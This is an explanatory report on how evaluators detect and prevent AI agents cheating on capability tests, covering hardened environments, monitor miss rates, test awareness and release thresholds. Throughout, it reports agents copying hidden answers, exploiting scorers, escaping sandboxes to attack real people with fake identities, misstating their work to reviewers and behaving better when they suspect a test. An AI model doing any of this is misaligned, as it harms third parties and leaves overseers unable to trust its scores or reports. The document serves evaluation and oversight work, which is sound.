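The most direct way to test reviewers is to add transcripts of known cheating to their pile without telling them, and count how many they find. By the rule of three, if they find all 30 planted cases, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the reviewers miss no more than about 10% of cases like those. Lowering that limit to 5% requires them to find all of about 60 planted cases. Dubois and colleagues suggest using synthetic data when real examples are scarce.

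To learn how well a monitor catches unfamiliar cheating, the evaluator needs people outside the review team to invent new shortcuts. It could also hold back a whole category, for instance by building the monitor without any examples of sandbox bypasses and then testing it on some. The results still cover only shortcuts that somebody thought of, but they are a better guide to unfamiliar cheating than a test on the examples used to build the monitor.

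To estimate how many cases a review missed, a second team can search the same transcripts without seeing the first team's results. Suppose the first team finds 20 cases, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it catches about 60% of cheating. If its 15 cases are about 60% of the total, there are about 25 cases. Together the teams found 23, so both missed about two. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

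This estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same things, which is likely if they follow the same guidelines or use similar language models. A second review is more valuable when it draws on different evidence. AISI discovered its own July security incident because its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and only then did staff look at what the agents had been doing. (AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.)

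Outsiders can also do a second review if they have the transcripts. CAISI cites SWE-bench, whose public logs let people work out afterwards how a loophole in the project history had affected the leaderboard. AISI would have good reason not to publish all the transcripts from its hacking tests, since they would give away the solutions. For cases like this, CAISI suggests releasing a representative subset, or at least describing how the review was done.

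Evaluators can also repeat a task with the suspected shortcut removed, a check that doesn't require anyone to recognise cheating in a transcript. If the pass rate drops sharply, some of the earlier passes probably relied on the shortcut, even if reviewers had cleared them all. Being sure takes many runs, because even when a model's chance of passing hasn't changed, luck will produce a gap as wide as eight passes in ten before the removal and three in ten after it about 7% of the time. A result like three completions in ten on The Last Ones would be hard to confirm or overturn with only ten more attempts.

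An evaluator usually has to suspect a particular shortcut before removing it, although cutting off internet access removes many at once, including some that nobody has thought of. If the model scores lower afterward, the cause could also be the loss of legitimate help. But if the score stays about the same over enough runs, the evaluator has good evidence that it didn't depend on anything that was removed, even without knowing how often the model had tried to cheat.

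## Building tests with fewer shortcuts

Hardening means changing a test environment so that shortcuts are absent or don't earn a pass. If evaluators remove a shortcut before a test begins, they don't have to work out afterwards which runs used it.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks a misleading score down into three events, all of which usually have to happen: the test exposes a shortcut, the model uses it, and the scorer gives credit for the result. If a model reads a hidden answer file but nothing from the file ends up in its submission, the score is still sound. Reviewers check transcripts for signs that the model used a shortcut, whereas hardening stops the test from exposing the shortcut or the scorer from giving credit for the result.

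This account of what can go wrong is broader than AISI's definition of cheating. A model can search the web, reuse stored results or open a file without breaking any rule, and its score may still measure the wrong thing, so an evaluator who blocks only forbidden actions will leave some shortcuts open.

Shao and colleagues had an LLM judge check 2,385 transcripts from 15 sets of agent tasks. The judge found no misleading scores in some sets, but in Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI, it found them in 331 of 494 passing runs (67.0%). The rate was 65.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6, a gap small enough to be chance. Because models from two different developers had such similar rates, the tasks are probably a large part of the problem.

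### Answers on the internet

In most of the Frontier Science cases, the model found the published paper the problem came from and copied its solution. In a SWE-bench Pro task, the task's identifier pointed to the public code change that fixed the bug, and Claude Opus 4.8 found the change and copied the finished files.

Shao and colleagues recommend removing identifying details from tasks, or blocking access to the sites that host the answers. Removing the details is easy, but a model may still recognise a well-known puzzle from the problem itself. Blocking access is more reliable, and a complete block also covers sites the evaluator has never heard of.

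Neither repair helps if the model already knows the answer. One task in AutoLab, a set of research and engineering problems, called for an efficient sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best design is public, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote it out and received full marks. The transcript contains no sign that it searched for a design of its own. To measure whether a model can invent a design, evaluators need a problem with no published answer.

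In flag tasks, an evaluator can also generate a new flag for every run, so that a flag copied from a walkthrough would fail. The walkthrough's method would still work, though, so this fix would not have stopped Claude Sonnet 4.6 from passing with the extra slash it had read about.

### Answers left in the environment

Blocking internet access doesn't stop a model from finding answers stored on its own machine. In another SWE-bench Pro task, the reference solution and hidden tests were inside the container (a sealed-off software environment) where the model worked. Claude Opus 4.8 read them, ran the hidden tests, and confirmed that its files matched the reference solution byte for byte. Evaluators can prevent this by keeping hidden tests and reference solutions in a separate environment that the model can't reach, and running the scoring there.

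The order of a test's data can leak answers, just as a file can. Shao and colleagues built an example from a task in which a program has to work out, from data alone, which variables cause which. The data generator always listed causes before their effects. A program that assumed this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the assumption, although it had done almost none of the intended reasoning. The code looked ordinary, so a reviewer would have had to know how the generator worked to spot the problem. Shuffling the variables removes this leak.

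Feedback can give away an answer too. If a model can submit many times and see its score after each attempt, it can use the changes in score to work out the hidden answer. Evaluators can limit the number of submissions, as InterCode does by ending a run after three wrong flags, or give less detailed feedback. Both changes make a test less realistic when feedback is part of the real job, as it is for programmers, who can normally see which tests failed.

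### Scorers that accept wrong work

In one run on WildClawBench, a set of long agent tasks, the scorer gave full marks to an empty submission. The model hadn't exploited anything, so reviewers looking for cheating would have correctly cleared the run, even though the score was invalid.

The obvious check is to give the scorer bad work before any model takes the test. Empty files, nonsense and solutions with a known mistake should all fail. A scorer that passes this check can still miss subtler problems. Shao and colleagues constructed one in a speed test that used the same inputs for the warm-up and the timed part. The submitted program stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed part, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is normal programming practice, so there was little in the code to object to. Using fresh inputs for the timed part would fix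 the test.

BenchJack, a system by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), automates some of this work by analysing a benchmark's evaluation code and constructing exploits against it. This lets an evaluator see weaknesses before a model finds them. But as Shao and colleagues point out, a working exploit shows only that a scorer is vulnerable. It doesn't show that any model used the weakness or that any published score is wrong.

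A flag scorer accepts the right flag however the model obtained it. An evaluator could also require evidence from the target machine that the attack reached it, which would catch a model that had read the flag somewhere else. This check is harder to set up for a long network attack with several valid routes.

### How much a shortcut is worth

To measure the effect of a shortcut, Shao and colleagues compare the score a model gets with it and the score on the same task without it:

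G = score with the shortcut − score as intended

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 0.5 means half the available marks came from the shortcut. Evaluators can find the intended score by repairing the test and running it again, or by making some other fair comparison. The researchers had such a comparison in five cases.

| Case | What gave the score away | Source of the intended score | G |
|---|---|---|---|
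| WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty submission | Rescoring with a validity check | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench | A loophole in the scoring | Figures from the benchmark's authors | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench | Feedback that revealed the target | Figures from the benchmark's authors | 0.835 |
| Cause-and-effect task | The order of the variables | The task without the revealing order | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | The published source paper | Runs that did not use the source | 0.447 |

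These effects are large, but we can't infer from them how inflated a typical score is, and Shao and colleagues make no claim about averages. The table includes only cases where somebody had already found a working shortcut and had a score to compare it with. The cause-and-effect case was an experiment the researchers built themselves, and the EdgeBench cases are faults its developers caught while building it.

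On Frontier Science, runs whose answers closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403, a difference of 0.447. That difference needs careful interpretation, because if the groups were split by whether the model happened to find the paper, they may also differ in other ways. Rerunning the test with the paper out of reach would give stronger evidence of how much the paper raised scores.

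Across a whole set of tasks, a shortcut raises the score by roughly the share of runs it affects multiplied by the average gap in those runs. For example, a shortcut with a gap of 0.8 that affects one run in ten adds 8 percentage points. This makes the table easier to reconcile with the 7.6 points that Composer 2.5 lost when Cursor sealed the environment.

Hardening can also greatly reduce how often models use shortcuts. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Thaman gave models tool-using tasks that contained opportunities to cheat, and found that hardening the environment cut exploits by 87.7% in relative terms. The absolute drop depends on the starting rate, since the same cut would take a rate of 40% down to about 5%, or a rate of 5% down to about 0.6%. Thaman had also put the shortcuts into the tests and so knew where they were, an advantage most evaluators lack.

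### Broken tasks and unclear rules

A task with no honest solution encourages shortcuts, as AISI found when it accidentally set an unsolvable one. The usual precaution is to run a reference solution in the finished environment. This confirms that the machines work, but it can miss a fault in the prompt, because whoever wrote the solution already knows things the model has to be told. Someone who hasn't seen the solution should therefore check that the prompt contains everything needed to solve the task.

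Unclear scope rules are the easiest fault to fix. The evaluator can name the systems in scope and say whether the model may search the web and what it should do if the task seems impossible. Kouremetis found that such instructions reduce cheating a good deal but don't eliminate it, which is a problem if the forbidden action could harm someone. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance the Australian government published in November 2026, cautions against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting what agents have permission to do, giving them credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

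### AISI's July incident

Faulty prompts, unstated limits and open internet access all contributed to AISI's security incident in July 2026. The institute was testing seven models to compare an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. Agents went out of bounds in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

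Of the 10 runs that went out of bounds, about nine were by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and one was by GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 21% of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The other five models had none in their 44 runs combined. AISI counted 19 separate actions in the 10 runs, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of these actions belonged to one connected line of activity, so the percentages are not a fair measure of how the models behave in general.

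AISI gave the agents open internet access to make the tests realistic, since a capable human attacker would have it, and because the agents needed to download tools. The same connection let them contact strangers. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

The incident also exposed a measurement problem. Evaluators normally treat each run as a fresh attempt, but here a later run could benefit from an earlier one. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. If a later agent had passed with that help, its transcript might have shown only that it had found something useful online. Wiping the sandbox between runs would not have prevented this, because the material was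 on the public internet.

### What AISI changed

AISI changed how it runs its hacking tests before resuming most of its testing. Agents no longer have internet access, and AISI provides the resources they need locally. AISI now monitors evaluations while they are running, not just afterwards. Agents also get clearer instructions, and staff carry out checks before each run. AISI describes these changes as a first phase, completed with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency.

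Blocking the agents' internet access is probably the most important of these changes. It would have prevented all 19 actions, regardless of what the agents understood or whether their prompts were faulty. Clearer instructions help only if the model follows them, and live monitoring helps only if the monitor recognises a problem in time. AISI made a similar point in its incident report, saying that good containment shouldn't depend on a model choosing to stay within its limits.

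Removing internet access should also make scores more trustworthy, because looking up solutions on the web was among the most common forms of cheating in AISI's July analysis. Models could still take shortcuts inside the test environment, such as attacking the evaluation software, and they may try these more often when they can't search the web. Kouremetis reported this kind of shift when a prompt discouraged web searches without technically blocking them.

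### What a closed test leaves out

A real attacker can read manuals, download tools and look up known flaws in the target's software. A model that fails without these resources might succeed with them. A test that withholds them can make a model look safer than it is, just as counting every cheated run as a failure can.

An open test doesn't necessarily reproduce an attacker's situation either, because the internet may offer walkthroughs of the test itself as well as the general help an attacker would have. Comparing an open test with a closed one shows only the combined effect of the two:

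open score − closed score = gain from shortcuts + gain from legitimate help

A third condition can partly separate legitimate help from shortcuts. The evaluator keeps the test closed to the internet but adds a local library of manuals, tools and records of known flaws, leaving out anything written about the tasks themselves. Suppose a model passes 60% of tasks with the open internet, 52% with the library, and 40% with neither. Legitimate help then accounts for about 12 points. The remaining 8 points come from shortcuts or from useful material that the library lacks. If the evaluator adds more material and the score stays at 52%, shortcuts become the likelier explanation.

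This takes three sets of runs, and the open set brings back the danger AISI ran into. An evaluator could reduce that danger by allowing connections only to a short list of sites. AISI already used similar fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and said after the incident that anyone wanting to grant internet access would have to justify it.

### Local copies, unreleased tasks and expert judges

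The simplest substitute for the internet is a stored copy of its useful parts. Every model gets the same material, which makes scores easier to compare. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that live tests change over time because the information online keeps growing. A stored copy stays fixed, but it slowly falls behind what an attacker can find.

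A copied library of documents also doesn't let a model set up accounts, use online services or deceive people, as attackers do. Evaluators can simulate some of these interactions. AISI's September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra used simulations to study attacks on software supply chains, the kind of behaviour that had reached real people in July.

Keeping tasks unreleased can also keep answers out of reach, without cutting off the internet. The audit by Shao and colleagues included five internal test suites as well as public ones. In the internal suites, they found misleading scores in three of 981 transcripts, or 0.3%. In the public suites, they found them in 42 of 432, or about 10%, excluding Frontier Science and any suites where they had picked out suspicious transcripts in advance. The comparison favours unreleased tasks, but it is loose because the suites test different skills, and researchers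 checking internal suites may be looking at tests that their colleagues had already repaired.

Unreleased tasks also have weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers increasingly train models on exercises that resemble benchmarks, so a model may have been trained on something very similar to an unreleased task. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faults. Many of the broken tasks and leaked answers in public benchmarks were found because anyone could inspect the tasks.

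Kapoor and colleagues propose using open-world evaluations to measure the limits of what models can do. In these evaluations, an agent works on one or a few long, realistic tasks. People may step in when it hits an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test, and experts then study the record of its work closely instead of relying on an automatic score. In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it lost track of where some credentials were.

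The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review process. A scorer that checked only whether the app was in the store would have recorded a pass without flagging the made-up number. Experts reading the record could credit the agent's work and also report the made-up number. Evaluators need to do roughly the same when an agent takes a shortcut in a hacking test.

There is also no flag to steal in an evaluation like this, although an agent can still find a ready-made answer. Kapoor and colleagues say that when an agent has internet access, it is hard to tell whether it can do a type of task or has looked up the answer to that particular one. They also say that such evaluations can't rank models cleanly, because results vary too much across a few runs. A single success is evidence that something is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it would happen. The records can run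 to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), so experts can miss things in them too.

An evaluation judged by experts doesn't have to use the live internet. One example from Kapoor and colleagues is a project in which Claude agents worked inside a sandbox to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. For dangerous capabilities, combining expert judgment with a closed environment looks better than either an open test or a simple closed one. The evaluator could compare models on a large closed suite with a local library, and have experts read every message from a few long attacks in a closed range to find out what the best model can do.

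AISI has moved towards more realistic cyber ranges. In December 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had autonomously compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI had not planted a route for the attackers to find. This removes one source of shortcuts, because there is no official solution to leak. It also makes a failure harder to interpret, because evaluators can't run a reference solution in advance. Nobody could be sure the task was possible until a model or person got in.

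### Why hardening has to be repeated

Repairing a test fixes only the shortcuts that somebody thought of. Shao and colleagues warn that new tasks can have the same leak as the old ones if the evaluator builds them in the same way, and that a stronger model may find a shortcut that earlier models overlooked. They therefore recommend another audit whenever the tasks, the models, the surrounding software or the scorer changes. An evaluator who tests each new model would be auditing more or less continuously.

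Models can also learn more about a sealed environment than its builders expect. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. It didn't need any of this to pass a test, but a model that can learn this much about its surroundings may also notice a weakness that the evaluators missed. In July, AISI described making use of that ability by having leading models search its research platform for configuration mistakes.

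Each repair also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. If a new model scores lower on the repaired test than its predecessor did on the original, it may be less capable, or it may have had fewer shortcuts. To tell which, the evaluator has to run the older model on the repaired test, which is possible only while that model is still available.

All of this takes money and time, and smaller evaluators have less of both. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Tests that can accurately measure hacking skill are also becoming too expensive to build, as larger tests use more and more computing power. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between repairing a doubtful task and finishing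 the evaluation.

Long, expert-judged tasks don't necessarily cost more to run. The iPhone app evaluation cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had finished its review, while the compiler cost about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues found that reported costs range from under $100 to tens of thousands of dollars, with no clear relationship to difficulty. For a hacking test, paying specialists to read the results may cost more than running the test.

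Smaller evaluators can use some existing tools that they don't have the resources to build. AISI has published its sandboxing toolkit, parts of its research software, and a tool that stops an evaluation once the estimate is precise enough. Tasks are harder to share, because each extra organisation with a copy increases the risk that the answers will leak. But a government institute could save a small non-profit months of work by giving it a hardened task suite.

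## What changes as models become more capable

In its July post, AISI argues that cheating could do more harm as models improve, even if they cheat no more often. The argument has three premises:

- The rate of attempted cheating doesn't have to rise with capability.
- More capable models may find shortcuts that are harder to detect and do more damage.
- The methods that catch cheating today may work less well on more capable models.

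Only the premise about rates came with data. Across the five models, AISI saw no clear link between capability and cheating. The other two premises were forecasts.

For test scores, the argument comes down to a multiplication:

overstatement = attempt rate × success rate × miss rate × unearned share

The success rate is the fraction of attempts that produce a pass. The miss rate is the fraction of those passes that reviewers fail to catch. The unearned share is the fraction of missed passes that the model could not have achieved without cheating.

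Suppose a model tries to cheat in 10% of runs, 40% of the attempts produce a pass, reviewers miss 10% of those passes, and half of the missed passes are unearned. Its score is then 0.2 percentage points too high. Suppose a later model also tries to cheat in 10% of runs, but 60% of its attempts produce a pass and reviewers miss 40% of those passes. If half of the missed passes are again unearned, its score is 1.2 points too high, which is six times the error at the same attempt rate.

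An error of 1.2 points is still small, unless the missed passes fall on the few hard tasks that matter most. The unearned share may also shrink as models improve, because a stronger model could honestly pass more of the tasks it cheats on. If that share fell from half to a quarter, the later model's error would be 0.6 points. The share probably wouldn't stay lower, since evaluators replace easy tasks with harder ones.

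### How well the forecasts have held up

The forecast about damage has the clearest support. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline sandbox in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Agents in AISI's own tests reached real people the same month. Much weaker models could hardly have done either, so more capable models can do more damage when they take shortcuts. The two cases don't show what share of cheating is dangerous, or whether that share is growing.

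Models have also found shortcuts that few evaluators would have expected. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by a research non-profit, includes a case that Anthropic reported in March. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them, even though the encoding was presumably meant to protect them.

There is less evidence that cheating is getting harder to detect. Without AISI's miss rate for each model, outsiders can't check whether its monitor misses more of the stronger models' cheating. Monitors are language models too, and they also improve. When Zhong and colleagues compared two Claude models as monitors, the stronger one caught more cheating on large tasks. AISI's forecast holds only if cheating becomes harder to spot faster than monitors improve.

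In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues expected the foundations of AI oversight to erode unless somebody intervened. Their report, *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and internal analysis. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, had found in AISI's pre-deployment testing that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some of them faster than expected. The erosion is therefore no longer purely a forecast, although nobody has yet measured how much extra cheating goes unnoticed as a result.

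### Can developers train it away?

If cheating depends on how developers train a model, as AISI infers, better training could reduce it. AISI calls this a more fundamental fix than detection, but warns it may not be easy, because people had reported the same behaviour in leading models more than a year earlier.

A year without a solution doesn't prove that the problem is hard, since developers may have put more effort into other things. But the problem had not gone away. According to MIRI, METR found in February and March that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a task set called MirrorCode, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the test software. Its successor, Claude Opus 4.7, tried to cheat far less often in AISI's tests, but probably mostly because the tasks were different.

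Training can teach a model to cheat. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting results. If the program that checks the results has a loophole, a model that exploits it earns the same reward as one that does the work. A developer can close the loophole or penalise the cheating it detects. But undetected cheating still earns the reward, so penalties can teach a model to avoid detection as well as, or instead of, teaching it not to cheat.

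### Gray Swan's figures for newer models

On at least one test, some of the newest models rarely cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, including these five:

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
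| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

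The rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Claude Fable 5.2's 4.1% could therefore come mainly from one scenario or from occasional cheating in many, and a company deciding where to use the model would want to know which.

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the interval for Claude Fable 5.2 is similar, its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could easily be due to chance, but its lead over Grok 4.7 is unlikely to be.

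Differences between models from the same company fit AISI's view that training matters. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, more than three times Opus 5.5's score. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the comparison is loose because Flash is Google's cheaper line.

Gray Swan has some commercial interest in the subject because it sells private evaluations to AI developers. According to Faisal, it pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. It keeps the benchmark's items private so that they stay out of training data.

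### Why these rates can't be set beside AISI's

GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of Gray Swan's. The two figures measure different things, so they are not evidence that OpenAI cut cheating about eighteenfold in a few months.

AISI's tasks involve hacking and have many boundaries to cross, while Gray Swan's are ordinary jobs. AISI counts every attempt its monitor finds, including failed ones, and pools all runs, whereas Gray Swan weights each scenario equally. Their definitions of cheating overlap but are not the same.

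Good behaviour on ordinary tasks may not carry over to hacking. In AISI's September hacking simulations, the earlier GPT-6 Astra behaved worse than OpenAI's older models. Measuring progress would require running the old and new models on the same tasks, with the same tools and detection method.

Two tests of cheating can produce very different results for the same models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on an unfinished benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The two models tied on Gray Swan's benchmark.

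### What a falling rate can mean

A lower measured cheating rate may mean that a model cheats less. It may also mean that the model recognises tests and behaves better in them, or that it cheats in ways the evaluator doesn't notice.

A fall in detected cheating could mean that models cheat less or that their cheating has become harder to detect. Suppose the share of runs that a monitor flags falls from 12% to 3%, with no false alarms. If the monitor catches 80% of cheating both times, the true rate has fallen from 15% to just under 4%. But the true rate could also have stayed at 15% while the share of cheating that the monitor catches fell from 80% to 20%.

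The tests that peralice ran on Claude Fable 5.2 provide some evidence for all three explanations. One used a honeypot, an environment designed to tempt a model into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%, which looks like a real improvement. When peralice told the models at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, at 53%, but Fable 5.2's fell to 7%.

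Fable 5.2 behaves much better when told that its behaviour is being tested, but this doesn't show how often it works that out for itself. The line telling it about the test may also have served as a hint to behave, much like the instructions in the Dreadnode study. The comparison covers only one environment, and peralice reasonably calls the work, which took a few days, very tentative.

The same tests found cheating that was easy to miss. Fable 5.2's rate was close to zero in almost every environment, and peralice began to think that Anthropic might have solved the more straightforward kinds of cheating. The grader had flagged a few runs, but these looked like false alarms given the model's account of its work. A closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers its solutions used, and the difference changed what the solutions did. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in the scoring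 of a programming task that was not a honeypot. A reviewer who relied on its explanations would have underestimated how often it cheated.

### When fewer visible faults are a worry

METR had raised this possibility in June, in its summary of testing GPT-5.6 Sol. It noted that the model had some fairly obvious faults, including cheating and concealing misbehaviour, and found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported them. If OpenAI's methods could detect these faults, they would probably also detect something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power or only pretended to share its developer's aims.

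METR added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. It took this possibility seriously because the incidents OpenAI shared included attempts by a model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, and because METR saw the model reason about the evaluation environment.

METR found the faults reassuring only because they had been detected. A drop in faults would also be good news if separate evidence showed that detection still worked as well as before.

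METR credited OpenAI with, among other practices, not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions there. If a developer penalised suspicious reasoning and it then disappeared, its absence would be much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

### AISI and Anthropic on the July incident

On 23 October 2026, AISI (2026) published its analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during the July tests, and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this is because of improved training or because the newer models realised they were being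 evaluated.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. If training produced that drop, it is substantial progress, though 30% is still a lot. But if the newer model mostly got better at recognising simulations, the drop is a poor guide to how it would behave on a live network.

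AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives reasons to be cautious about what models write on this subject. The researchers re-created the original evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often used invalid reasoning to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most pronounced in Mythos 5.

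Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Mythos 5 appeared to take the idea that its targets were fake as permission to attack them, while Fable 5.2 cheated less after reading that someone was measuring its behaviour. An evaluator who records only that a model "knew it was in a test" would not distinguish whether the model believed that nobody could get hurt or that it was being watched.

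Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That makes sense, because a model that correctly concludes it is in a simulation, but for bad reasons, may conclude the same when the targets are real, as Mythos 5 did in July. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test should count for less, since it may stop when the model thinks nobody is checking.

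### Telling the explanations apart

In principle, evaluators could tell the explanations apart by combining evidence from tasks with automatically detectable shortcuts and records of what the model does in real use.

| Explanation | Rate on tasks with detectable shortcuts | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| The model cheats less | Falls | Falls |
| It recognises tests | Falls | Stays the same |
| It cheats less visibly | Stays the same | Appears to fall |

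*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a leading set of coding and command-line tasks so that each contains a shortcut whose use a program can detect. The count therefore doesn't depend on a human reviewer or an LLM judge, and a model can't lower its rate by explaining its actions well. The benchmark also tests whether warnings in the prompt prevent shortcuts that the warnings don't describe, which is closer to the situation of an evaluator who doesn't know every weakness in a test.

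The method detects only the shortcuts that somebody built in. If a model ignored those and found a subtler one, its cheating rate would appear to fall. A model as wary as Fable 5.2 may also treat a planted shortcut as bait. Telling the model that it is in a test, as peralice did, is a useful extra check, but the result is informative only if the model's behaviour changes. If the rate stays the same, the model may have already recognised the test, or being tested may make no difference to how it behaves.

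Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they have to come from the developer or its customers. Cheating is also harder to confirm in these records because ordinary work seldom has an answer key. METR says traditional pre-deployment testing cannot show whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors, because checking this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. With that access, an evaluator could check whether the developer had used a monitor's flags to penalise the model during training. If the developer had done so, a low number of flags from the same monitor would be poor evidence that the model had stopped cheating.

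## How a distorted score changes a release decision

Before releasing a model, a developer compares its results on dangerous-capability tests with a capability threshold, the level at which the developer has said it will act. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer may add safeguards, limit access to vetted customers, or delay the release. Cheating changes the decision only if it moves the result across the threshold, so a score that is five points too high doesn't affect the decision when the threshold is 30 points away.

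### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) revises two thresholds, including one for AI that speeds up AI research and development. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) quotes this threshold as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". Anthropic judged that its models had not reached it, but was less confident than in earlier reports. Reaching it would trigger additional safeguards, according to the investing site Webull.

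No test directly measures the pace of research, so Anthropic has to infer it from task results, staff surveys and other evidence, which people can interpret differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from the company. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

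The other threshold concerns new biological and chemical weapons. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the models might well have met the threshold with the same test results.

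Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release, either. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped a commitment to slow down or stop, whatever its competitors did, if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

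### False alarms and missed dangers

Cheating on a capability test can lead a developer to treat a model as dangerous when it lacks the tested ability (a false alarm) or as safe when it has that ability (a missed danger). Which error can occur depends on whether evaluators catch the cheating and what they do next.

| Source of distortion | Effect on the score | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated passes that nobody detects | Too high | False alarm |
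| Detected cheating counted as failure | Too low, if the model could have passed honestly | Missed danger |
| Tools withheld that a real attacker would have | Too low | Missed danger |
| Refusals counted as failures | Too low | Missed danger |

Ordinary testing faults can also lower scores. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% less capable than it was on a set of software tasks. They also report that adding missing tools often improves an agent's performance by more than 10%. If evaluators look only for cheating, they will correct errors that make a model look too dangerous but miss many that make it look too safe.

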